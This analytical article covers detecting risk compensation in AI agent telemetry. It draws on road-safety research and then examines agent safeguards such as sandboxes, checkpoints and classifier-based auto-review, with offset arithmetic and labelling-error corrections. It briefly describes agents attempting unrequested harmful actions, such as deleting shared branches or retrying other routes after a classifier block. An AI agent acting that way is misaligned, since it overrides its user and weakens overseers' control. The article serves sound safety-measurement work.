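# Detecting risk compensation in AI agent deployment telemetry

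## Risk compensation, agent safeguards and usage records

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk, or less care, when they feel better protected. Researchers have studied it mostly on the road, where a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. It may also occur with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies add safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent or reverse harmful actions. A user who trusts a safeguard may hand over riskier work or stop watching, and so lose part of the protection. Agent products also keep records of their use, called telemetry, and a change in users' behaviour should leave traces there.

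### Peltzman, Wilde and the size of the offset

In the best-known test of risk compensation, the economist Sam Peltzman asked in 1975 whether the safety equipment required in US cars since the 1960s had saved lives. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews the study. Peltzman took accident data from 1947 to 1972, projected the pre-regulation pattern forward, and compared the projection with what happened. He found no effect on the highway death rate, but deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and property-damage crashes had become more common.

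Peltzman's explanation was economic. Drivers want speed, thrills or an earlier arrival, which he lumped together as "driving intensity", and they accept a higher chance of dying to get it. Seat belts and padded dashboards reduce the added risk of death from driving more intensely, so drivers rationally choose to do more of it. This leaves them in more danger than if they had kept their old habits with the same equipment, but not necessarily in more danger than before the rules.

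The offset fraction puts a number on that loss. It is the share of a safeguard's predicted harm reduction that disappears because users change their behaviour:

$$\text{offset fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual reduction in harm}}{\text{predicted reduction in harm}}$$

The prediction assumes that users behave as they did before the change. Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety website, calls a prediction made on this assumption an engineering estimate. Suppose airbags would cut injuries by 25 percent if nobody drove differently, but injuries fall by only 15 percent because people drive faster (both numbers are invented). Faster driving has cancelled 10 of the predicted 25 percentage points, so the offset fraction is 0.4, a partial offset. A fraction of 1 is a full offset, which means that injuries did not fall at all. A fraction above 1 means that injuries rose, and a fraction below zero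 means that people drove more carefully.

Peltzman's result amounts to a full offset, though his model does not predict the size of the response. Other researchers soon disputed the finding. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted it with several studies in which belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. The full offset probably reflects Peltzman's data and model rather than a general pattern in how people drive.

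The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, compares this target level of risk to a thermostat setting. Opening a window cools the room for a while, then the heating brings the temperature back up. On this view, a safety device that doesn't change the target reduces accidents only temporarily, because riskier behaviour always ends up offsetting nearly all of its benefit.

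Wilde's supporters cite Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic in 1967, after which deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. The same thing would happen if drivers had no fixed target level of risk and simply overestimated a new danger, then learned better. Vrolix reports a more basic complaint, that the theory explains neither how people set their target nor how anyone could measure it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation, which is a pattern in what people do, from homeostasis, which is a proposed mental mechanism behind it. Telemetry can provide evidence about the pattern but very little about the mechanism.

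One part of Wilde's theory that does apply to agents is its choice of denominator for accident rates. The theory is about accidents per hour of exposure or per head, and it allows that safer roads may reduce accidents per kilometre because people then drive further. Similarly, an agent's harms per tool call could fall while harms per user per month stay the same, because each user runs the agent more.

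### Who responds, and in which direction

Hedlund surveyed this debate in a lecture published in 2000, describing risk compensation as people "using up" added safety. He also proposed four conditions that make a response likely, which Vrolix sets out as an index: visibility, effect, motivation and control.

People do not compensate for a safeguard they don't notice. Users can hardly miss a request for approval in the middle of a task, but they may work for months without knowing that a sandbox blocks the agent from accessing most of the machine.

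The measure must also affect the person by changing either the task or how dangerous it feels. An undo button that a user has relied on twice probably changes both, but a spending limit set at fifty times the usual bill doesn't change either.

Agent users have a clear motive to take more risk, because it saves them time. They can skip reading a long list of code changes, or give the agent a software release that they would once have done themselves.

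Control varies more, because a freelancer can give an agent access to anything on their own laptop, while an employer may forbid whole classes of action. But employees still decide how carefully to read what the agent proposes. On Hedlund's index, many agent users therefore look at least as likely to respond as drivers. This prediction comes from road safety, and nobody has yet confirmed it for agents.

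People can also respond to a safeguard by taking more care. In *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) used records from cars' onboard sensors to see how drivers behaved with different warning systems. With blind-spot detection, which alerts drivers to a vehicle alongside and requires no immediate action, drivers had 6.76 percent fewer hard-braking events a day and 9.34 percent fewer speeding events. With lane-departure and forward-collision warnings, which require an instant reaction, hard braking rose by 5.65 percent and speeding by 5.34 percent. According to *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an account from Agarwal's business school, Texas McCombs, the sample covered 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019, and both effects grew with each month of use.

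Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a calm alert gives drivers time to reflect and learn, whereas an urgent one triggers a reflex and leaves them feeling looked after. That may be right, but hard braking is an awkward measure for a system meant to make people brake. The speeding result is easier to interpret because collision warnings are not meant to make drivers speed. New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*, a news report on the study, defines speeding as driving more than one standard deviation above the average speed on the same stretch of road.

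The losses were still small. Yang and colleagues estimate that extra hard braking reduced the urgent warnings' safety benefit by 1.71 percent, and extra speeding reduced it by 1.66 percent. Blind-spot detection had a negative offset fraction because the change in driving added protection. Less hard braking cut collisions by 2.17 percent, and less speeding cut them by 3.14 percent.

Accident records support the same conclusion. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, followed every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and linked each to police accident reports. Carmakers added driver-assistance systems, which include automatic emergency braking as well as warnings, to different versions of the same model at different times. The top version of the Acura MDX got them in model year 2015, the middle version in 2018, and the basic version not at all in that period. Comparing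 such near-identical cars, Maheshri and colleagues found that the systems cut single-vehicle accidents by 14 percent and multivehicle accidents by 11 percent. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by roughly a third. The estimated effect on fatal multivehicle accidents was close to zero and very uncertain, ranging from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise.

These figures already include whatever drivers did in response, so they rule out a full offset for ordinary accidents. They cannot show the size of a partial offset, because calculating it requires both the predicted and the actual reduction. Maheshri and colleagues measured only the actual reduction, which was all they needed. A company that counts only the incidents its agents cause, with and without a safeguard, will also be unable to calculate the size of a partial offset.

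### Agents and their safeguards

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and chooses a tool call, a single action taken through software, such as running a command or sending an email. It receives the result, chooses the next call, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Safeguards act at different points in this loop and can lead to different responses.

| Safeguard | How it works | What a user might do in response |
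|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Holds one action until the user approves or refuses it | Approve without reading |
| Sandbox | Confines commands to a restricted set of files and network connections | Let the agent run unfamiliar code |
| Checkpoint | Saves earlier versions of files so that the user can go back | Accept large edits unread |
| Automatic action review | Has a second model judge an action before it runs | Stop watching, or hand over more sensitive work |
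| Spending cap | Stops the agent at a set cost | Start long, vague jobs and leave them |

A checkpoint restores files, but it cannot recall an email or undo a payment. A user who expects it to reverse every action has misjudged its protection, and users can misjudge any of the five safeguards.

Permission prompts are unusual safeguards because they depend entirely on the user's attention. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, David Gomes and Travis McPeak of Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor's alternative is a small model that reviews actions just before they run. It can open files first, since a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. When it blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which often finds a safer route without interrupting the user.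 The reviewer blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and allowlists or sandboxes already cover many of the rest. About 7 percent of chats that use Auto-review involve at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how users' behavior has changed.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's documentation, describes the available modes. In Manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network connections one at a time. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place, though some actions skip its review. Some actions are never approved automatically in any mode, including recognised commands to delete critical folders and the use of any tool that the user has marked with an "ask" rule. Users can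 also write permission grants, which are standing rules that let the agent take a kind of action without asking again, and "deny" rules, which block an action in every mode.

Auto mode is therefore designed to replace most of the user's own checking rather than add protection on top of it. When users move from Manual to auto mode, they necessarily approve fewer actions by hand, however cautious they remain. This fall results from the feature itself, so it is not evidence of risk compensation. Analysts can instead look for risk compensation in the tasks users hand over, the permission grants they write and how carefully they review the actions that still reach them.

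### One session as a log

The log below is invented, and products differ in which fields they keep. The user wants a fault in some invoicing software repaired.

| Time | Event | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Session starts | Manual mode; sandbox on; model version; $5 spending cap |
| 09:02:31 | Request | Fix a failing date test and push the fix to the shared code |
| 09:02:44 | Tool call: read a file | Ran without a prompt |
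| 09:03:05 | Tool call: run the tests | Permission prompt; user approved after 4 seconds |
| 09:04:12 | Tool call: edit a file | Permission prompt; user approved after 21 seconds; checkpoint saved |
| 09:05:50 | Mode change | User switched from Manual to auto |
| 09:06:20 | Tool call: run the tests | Classifier allowed it |
| 09:07:02 | Tool call: delete old backups | Classifier blocked it and sent the agent a reason |
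| 09:07:30 | Tool call: push to the shared code | Classifier allowed it |
| 09:07:41 | Session ends | Six tool calls; two user approvals; one block; cost $0.42 |

The request at 09:02:31 already included the riskiest completed action, a push to code that colleagues also use, more than three minutes before the switch to auto mode. The push itself came after the switch, so an analyst who had the tool calls but not the request could conclude that the user felt safer in auto mode and let the agent go further. Sessions that change mode partway through also need a mode recorded for each action, because a single label would be wrong for part of the session.

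The log also omits some information entirely. Four seconds is long enough to read a short command, but the log doesn't show whether the person read it or ignored it. If the repair is faulty, the damage will appear in next month's invoices, which the log doesn't cover.

### Counterfactual and confound

The largest gap is what the same user would have done that morning without auto mode. They might still have asked for the push, or they might have done it themselves. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, so an analyst needs a stand-in for it.

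Random assignment gives the best comparison groups. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a Finnish study of reflector posts, which help drivers see the edge of the road at night. The researchers put posts along 548 kilometres of randomly chosen road sections and compared them with 586 kilometres without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and there was no sign that the accident rate per kilometre fell. Because the sections were chosen at random, those without posts were a fair guide to how people would have driven on the others if no posts had been installed.

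Without such a comparison, a change in behaviour caused by something else, called a confound, can look like an effect of the safeguard. Road deaths in Texas rose by 19.5 percent between 2010 and 2018, while driver-assistance systems were spreading, so a simple before-and-after chart would suggest that the systems were causing deaths. Maheshri and colleagues attribute the rise largely to a 20.39 percent increase in miles driven, and calculate that the systems on their own would have lowered deaths by 1.89 percent. The same mistake is possible with agent logs. If a team turns on auto mode in the month it begins moving a customer database, its tool calls will become riskier whether or not anyone on the team feels safer.

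## Separating a safeguard's protection from the change in user behaviour

A count of incidents mixes a safeguard's protection with the users' response to it. Splitting expected harm into four terms helps to pull the two apart:

$$H = N \times d \times g \times s$$

*N* is the number of tasks users hand over in a month, and *d* is the average number of dangerous actions the agent attempts per task. *g* is the share of those actions that gets through every check, and *s* is the average severity of the ones that do. As an invented example, suppose users hand over 1,000 tasks in a month, the agent attempts one dangerous action per 50 tasks, half of these get through, and each does 500 dollars of damage. The expected monthly total is then ten harmful actions and a loss of 5,000 dollars.

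Most safeguards act directly on *g* or *s*. The other two terms depend mainly on what users ask for.

| Term | Direct effect of a safeguard | Effect if users respond |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks, *N* | Usually none | Users hand over more work |
| Dangerous actions per task, *d* | Usually none, though a blocked agent may try again another way | Users choose riskier tasks or write wider permission grants |
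| Share that gets through, *g* | A classifier or sandbox stops more actions | Users read the remaining prompts less carefully |
| Severity, *s* | A checkpoint or spending cap limits the damage | Users give the agent access to more valuable data |

Two papers argue that safeguards could make people less careful, though neither measures the effect. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that systems for reversing agents' actions could weaken users' incentive to monitor their agents, because the consequences of poor oversight would fall on whoever runs the reversal system. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) predicts a similar response from developers, who have less reason to build good checks on whether an action matches what the user wanted if automatic recovery is easy and reliable. Weaker checks would raise *g* even if no user behaved differently, so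 an analyst should record changes to the product separately from changes in user behaviour.

### Working out an offset

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that gives one value of *g* for manual approval and another for auto mode. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen had changed, so the command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

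Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers caught. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

The share getting through therefore falls from 0.864 to 0.110. If the other three terms stay the same, harm should fall by about 87 percent.

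Now suppose that users respond by handing over work with twice as many dangerous actions (again, an invented number). Harm would be about 25 percent of its old level, so the actual fall would be 75 percent. The offset fraction is then

$$1 - \frac{0.745}{0.873} \approx 0.15$$

So users would have lost about 15 percent of the predicted gain. The same sum works for any size of response. If *r* is the share of harm that would remain at unchanged behaviour, and users multiply the number of dangerous actions by *k*, then

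$$\text{offset fraction} = \frac{r(k-1)}{1-r}$$

A rise in dangerous actions fully cancels the safeguard's gain when *k* equals 1/*r*, which with these figures means an almost eightfold rise. That large margin depends heavily on how often the testers missed dangerous commands.

### Testing the sum

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a wrong approval couldn't hurt them. Someone whose customer database is at stake may well read more closely. Real users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so we can't use this figure to estimate the share of dangerous commands that users would fail to catch.

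Auto mode may also do worse outside the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The table below shows how the sum changes under less favourable assumptions. The reviewer who catches 70 percent is hypothetical.

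| Reviewer catches | Classifier misses | Predicted fall in harm | Result if dangerous actions double | Offset fraction | Rise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 11% | 87% | Harm falls 75% | 0.15 | 7.8 times |
| 13.6% | 17% | 80% | Harm falls 61% | 0.24 | 5.1 times |
| 70% | 11% | 63% | Harm falls 27% | 0.58 | 2.7 times |
| 70% | 17% | 43% | Harm rises 13% | 1.31 | 1.8 times |

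If the classifier misses 11 percent, the same doubling removes 15 percent of the gain for a typical tester and 58 percent for the careful reviewer. If it misses 17 percent, the doubling leaves the careful reviewer worse off than before. For someone who catches 95 percent of dangerous commands, auto mode roughly doubles expected harm even if their behaviour stays the same. The offset fraction has no useful meaning in that case because there is no predicted reduction to offset. Anthropic similarly calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

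The experiment does not measure how much *k* changes when people get auto mode. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. That gap should not be treated as the actual fall in harm and divided by the predicted 87 percent, because the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the two groups of users may have differed from the start. The figures also leave out harmful actions that users directly requested, including any they requested because they felt safer in auto mode.

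### Mechanical and behavioural change

To estimate *k*, or a loss of care, an analyst has to find a change in user behaviour in the logs. But the product causes many of the changes in the logs without any user acting differently. For example, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use.

Imagine a user who gets 100 prompts a day and properly reads 30 of them. After the sandbox arrives, they get 16. If they still read 30 percent, they now read about five a day, and a chart of careful reviews would show a collapse even though their habits are the same. If *P* is the number of prompts, *q* is the share that the user reads properly, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after, the change in careful reviews splits into two parts:

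$$P_1q_1 - P_0q_0 = \underbrace{(P_1-P_0)\,q_0}_{\text{mechanical}} + \underbrace{P_1\,(q_1-q_0)}_{\text{behavioural}}$$

If the share also falls from 30 to 25 percent, careful reviews drop from 30 a day to 4. Of the 26 lost reviews, 25.2 are mechanical and only 0.8 are behavioural.

This split is still too simple, because the sandbox also changes the mix of prompts. It removes those for commands it can safely contain, so the 16 that remain of the old 100 are for commands that need to reach outside it. A user with unchanged habits would probably read a larger share of these, so a steady 30 percent could hide a loss of care. A more reliable method is to compare the same kind of action before and after the sandbox was added, such as requests to contact an outside server.

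Mechanical changes can also make users look more careful. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any permission grants broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. It doesn't edit the user's settings file. An analyst who counted the grants in force would think users had tightened their permissions, even if none had changed a setting.

The same fall in prompts can be a mechanical effect of the safeguard in one product and a change in user behaviour in another. Cline, a coding agent, saves a copy of the project after every action, and its documentation tells users that they can let the agent move fast and roll back instead of carefully reviewing each change. It adds that these checkpoints "make auto-approve practical". Saving a copy doesn't itself remove any prompts. If a user reads this advice and turns on auto-approve, the prompts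 disappear because of what the user did. That change counts towards the offset, even though the company encouraged it.

Counts of user actions don't always measure how careful users are. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), people could work through a chat assistant or do the work directly. The researchers expected them to avoid the assistant for riskier operations, but they used it more for deleting records than for updating them (an average of 0.386 chat interactions against 0.250). This may be because people handle risk by using the assistant more carefully, which a count of interactions would miss. Counts can also overstate care. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

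### The unprotected-outcome test

One way around this difficulty is to look at harms that the safeguard cannot prevent. The safeguard has no direct effect on *g* or *s* for those harms. If these harms become more common after the safeguard is introduced, and nothing else has changed, users must be behaving differently.

Peltzman had noticed road deaths shifting from drivers towards pedestrians. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested the same idea more carefully in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. Seat belts protect the people wearing them, but not pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If belts make people drive carelessly, deaths among people outside the car should rise as more drivers wear them.

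Cohen and Einav used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, when nearly every state adopted a seat belt law, at different times. Places with more belt use also had more deaths outside the car, which is consistent with Peltzman's risk-compensation hypothesis but could also happen if people buckle up because their roads are dangerous. The link disappeared or reversed when Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time. They then isolated the part of the rise in belt use that came from the laws, and found that it clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

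Cohen and Einav left one inconsistent result unexplained. Some states have primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. These laws were associated with a rise of about 8 or 9 percent in deaths among people outside the car when Cohen and Einav measured deaths in proportional terms, but not when they measured the death rate in absolute terms.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis, extended it to 2019 and added a newer method that lets a law's effect differ between states and over time. Their main results again showed no significant change in deaths outside the car. When they measured the change in proportional terms, primary enforcement was still associated with a rise in the data up to 1997, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant in the data up to 2019. When they gave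 populous states more weight, states that upgraded to primary enforcement had more deaths outside the car in three of four versions of the analysis, which they describe as consistent with risk compensation. Overall, the evidence is against a large response to seat belts, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

For agents, a natural case is a feature that restores only files. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* promoted checkpoints as a way to take on "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", but a checkpoint can't recall an email. An analyst could count mistaken emails, perhaps by looking for messages that the user corrects within a day in another message to the same person. If mistaken emails became more common among users who got checkpoints than they would have been without checkpoints, file recovery could not be the direct cause.

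Rewinding in Claude Code can restore the conversation as well as the files, and it puts the old request back in the input box. If the user runs the request again, the agent may send the same email twice. The analyst should leave such repeats out of the count, because they would raise it even if the user were taking no more risk than before.

A rise in mistaken emails also gives a rough value for *k*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mistaken emails rise by 10 percent and that checkpoints would have removed 60 percent of file damage if users had not changed their behaviour. Then *k* is 1.1, *r* is 0.4, and the offset fraction for file damage is about 0.07. This assumes users have become equally careless about emails and files.

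A driver who speeds endangers everyone nearby, but an agent's user can be relaxed about one kind of action and strict about another. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 students use a general-purpose agent for everyday tasks. The students gave it wide freedom on low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. Users like these could stop reading file edits while still checking every email. A rise in mistaken emails would be good evidence of risk compensation, but the absence of a rise would be weak evidence about how users treat their files.

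A better choice is an unprotected harm that users are unlikely to distinguish from the protected one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover files that the agent changes by running shell commands. A user who has stopped worrying about file edits has probably stopped worrying about shell commands too, so damage from those commands should reveal a drop in care that wouldn't show up in emails. The same measure wouldn't work for Cline, because it also saves a copy of the project after each command.

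Switching from Manual mode to Auto mode removes the user's own check on most edits inside the project folder, so bad edits there could become more common even if users handed over the same work. Damage from those edits might be mistaken for an unprotected outcome because Auto mode's classifier doesn't review them.

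## Measuring how risky the delegated tasks and permissions are

Calculating the offset sum requires a value for *k*, the factor by which dangerous actions multiply after a safeguard is introduced. Harms such as mistaken emails give a rough value, but they are rare and often discovered late. An analyst can also measure how much of the delegated work would be hard to reverse. The irreversibility mix divides delegated actions into the shares that someone can fully undo, can undo with some loss or effort, and cannot undo. If users feel safer and take more risk, the last two shares should grow.

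### Labelling an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

- R0 actions, such as reading a file, change nothing.
- R1 actions allow exact restoration.
- R2 actions allow a known remedy at a limited cost.
- R3 actions need another person, an outside process or open-ended effort to put right.
- R4 actions are irreversible, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

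To divide the mix into three parts, an analyst could count R1 as fully reversible, R2 and R3 as reversible with effort or expense, and R4 as irreversible, and keep R0 separate.

Classifying a call's risk requires its arguments and circumstances as well as the tool's name. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to the call together with its arguments, because the same tool may delete a filtered selection of records or all of them. The same action can also have different effects in different circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved drafts, text from a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a rich editor was lost in all three.

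Sufi also reviewed 148 of the draft labels, agreed with 75 and chose a more severe class for 67. These counts aren't an error rate, because Sufi mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. But some of the disagreements were about questions that any team should settle before labelling, such as whether an outsider might have seen the result and who can reverse it.

Reach needs a separate label that records whether an action can affect only the user's own files, systems shared with colleagues, or customers and the public. A single severity score is simpler, but it would combine reach with reversibility, and many safeguards change how reversible an action is without changing its reach.

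The analyst should label actions from before and after a new safeguard launches as if the safeguard didn't exist. Waghmare and Sufi let a private file edit drop to R1 if the system has confirmed a saved copy, which is sensible for deciding whether an agent should ask permission. In a study of risk compensation, however, this rule would make the mix of delegated actions look safer on the day checkpoints launched, even if users kept delegating the same edits.

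### Choosing the unit and the denominator

In an invented example, a user delegates ten tasks across five sessions in one week. Eight are code repairs that take 60 tool calls each. The other two take five calls each and end with an email to a customer. These two emails are the only irreversible actions, and they are sent in different sessions. A product update then halves the number of calls that a repair takes.

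| Share with an irreversible action | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 of 490 (0.4%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Tasks | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Sessions | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The share per tool call has almost doubled, although the user has delegated the same work. Sessions vary in how much work they contain, because one person may open a new session for each task while another keeps one open all day. The task, or the request that starts it, is closest to the user's decision, so it is usually the best unit for the mix. An analyst can label each task by its least reversible action.

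Shares still don't measure volume. Because *k* multiplies the total number of dangerous actions, estimating it also requires a monthly count of those actions for each user.

The measured share of risky tools also depends on whether the total includes tools that change nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools, 115 are irreversible, which is 21.5 percent of all the tools but 56.7 percent of those that change anything. Weighting tools by popularity can also change the result. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that those able to modify something outside the agent made up 36 percent of the tools but 65 percent of downloads, up from 27 percent of downloads 16 months earlier. Downloads count installations, not tool calls, so they don't show how often agents used these tools.

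Duplicates can distort any of these counts. A resumed conversation copies its earlier calls into the new transcript, so *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) counts each call once.

### Requested, attempted and executed actions

A user's request, the action the agent attempts and the action that runs can all differ. Anthropic describes a user who asked for a clean-up of "old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode is designed to block such a deletion. The records would then show a vague request and an attempt at an irreversible deletion that was never executed.

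| Stage | Where to find it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The user's instructions | The user |
| Attempted | All the agent's tool calls, including blocked ones | The user, the agent's model, and retries after a block |
| Executed | The calls that ran | Everything above, plus the safeguard |

The user chooses only the request. A new classifier stops dangerous calls from running, so the executed actions could look safer even while users were asking for riskier work. Attempted actions can make the requests look riskier than they were, because the agent looks for another way when auto mode blocks an action. Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so one request could leave several dangerous attempts in the log. Grouping attempts by the request that led to them avoids counting one decision several times.

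Requests are harder to label than tool calls because people leave things out. When Anthropic graded the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, it scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A similar pair of labels would work for requests, with one for the riskiest action the user named and another for how much the user left to the agent. Someone who used to write "delete these three branches" and now writes "tidy up the project" has named a milder action but delegated more, which an analyst would miss by labelling only the named action.

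The mix also depends on which users are active. In *Delegating or Doing?*, differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant. It's therefore safer to calculate each user's change before averaging, so that a few heavy users arriving or leaving don't shift the result.

### A million scored tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied this kind of labelling to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other organisations use to build Claude models into their own software. Claude scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if the action goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged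 3.6.

Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures cover a single period, so they don't show whether people with safeguards delegated riskier work than they would have without them.

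Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying calls because of privacy rules, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The 73 percent figure therefore probably overstates direct oversight, though a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic uses the risk scores to compare actions with one another and puts less weight on any single score.

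Some of the riskiest actions may not have been real. The group with an average risk score of 6.0 involved hidden code for stealing API keys, the credentials that give software access to a service. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. When a new safeguard launches, customers may test it by staging attacks, which would raise measured risk even if nobody had delegated anything more dangerous. An analyst who can identify test accounts should remove them before measuring risk.

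The sample also overweights long tasks, because a task with 200 calls is 200 times as likely to contribute a given sampled call as a task with one. Anthropic had no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so it could not calculate the share per task.

### How labelling errors distort a rare share

With almost a million calls, sampling error on the 0.8 percent is only about 0.02 percentage points. Labelling errors can be much larger. Let *p* be the true share of irreversible calls, *h* the proportion of them that the labelling model catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the proportion of other calls that it wrongly labels irreversible. The measured share *m* is then

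$$m = hp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose 0.8 percent of calls are truly irreversible, and the model catches all of them but has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Out of 100,000 calls, it correctly labels 800 as irreversible and wrongly labels 992 of the other 99,200. The measured share is 1.8 percent, more than double the true share, and most of the labelled calls are mistakes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, even a small false-positive rate produces more false cases than true ones.

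Common categories are much less sensitive. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for agents, and its classifier flagged 26.1 percent of them. In a validation set, the classifier caught 82.5 percent of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the others. An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the equation above for the true share:

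$$p = \frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

This correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives 26.5 percent, almost the same as the raw figure. With the same error rates and a measured share of 0.8 percent, it gives minus 6.5 percent. A share can't be negative, so the error rates can't be right for that sample. A model with a 5.8 percent false-positive rate would flag far more than 0.8 percent of calls even if none were irreversible.

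Anthropic's 0.8 percent is the share of calls that a model labeled irreversible, which may differ from the true share. If the false-positive rate were 0.4 percent, the true share would be about 0.4 percent. If there were no false positives but the model missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6 percent.

When risky calls are rare, correcting their measured share for labelling errors takes a lot of checking by hand. A labelling model that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless calls could still have a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, which would roughly double the measured share if the true share were 1 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless calls without a mistake. The checks must also use the same unit as the share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) calls its correction illustrative, partly because it measured how many error patterns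 its AI judge caught, while the share to be corrected was per conversational turn.

### Keeping the labelling model fixed

A study of risk compensation mainly needs the change in the share, and some of the error cancels when calculating that change. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if two samples have the same error rates, subtracting one measured share from the other removes the part caused by false positives alone and leaves the true difference multiplied by *h* − *f*.

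The invented figures below show how much the measurement depends on the error rates staying the same. The true share of irreversible calls rises by a quarter after a launch, and the labelling model catches 90 percent of them throughout.

| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.80% | 1.00% | Up 25% |
| Measured, false-positive rate stays at 1% | 1.71% | 1.89% | Up 10% |
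| Measured, false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | 1.71% | 1.40% | Down 19% |

With a fixed labelling model, the measured share rises by 0.18 percentage points, close to the true 0.20. But the measured proportional rise is much too small because false positives inflate both shares. An estimate of *k* is a ratio, so the analyst should correct both shares before dividing them. If the team switches to a better labelling model on launch day, a real increase in risk looks like a decrease.

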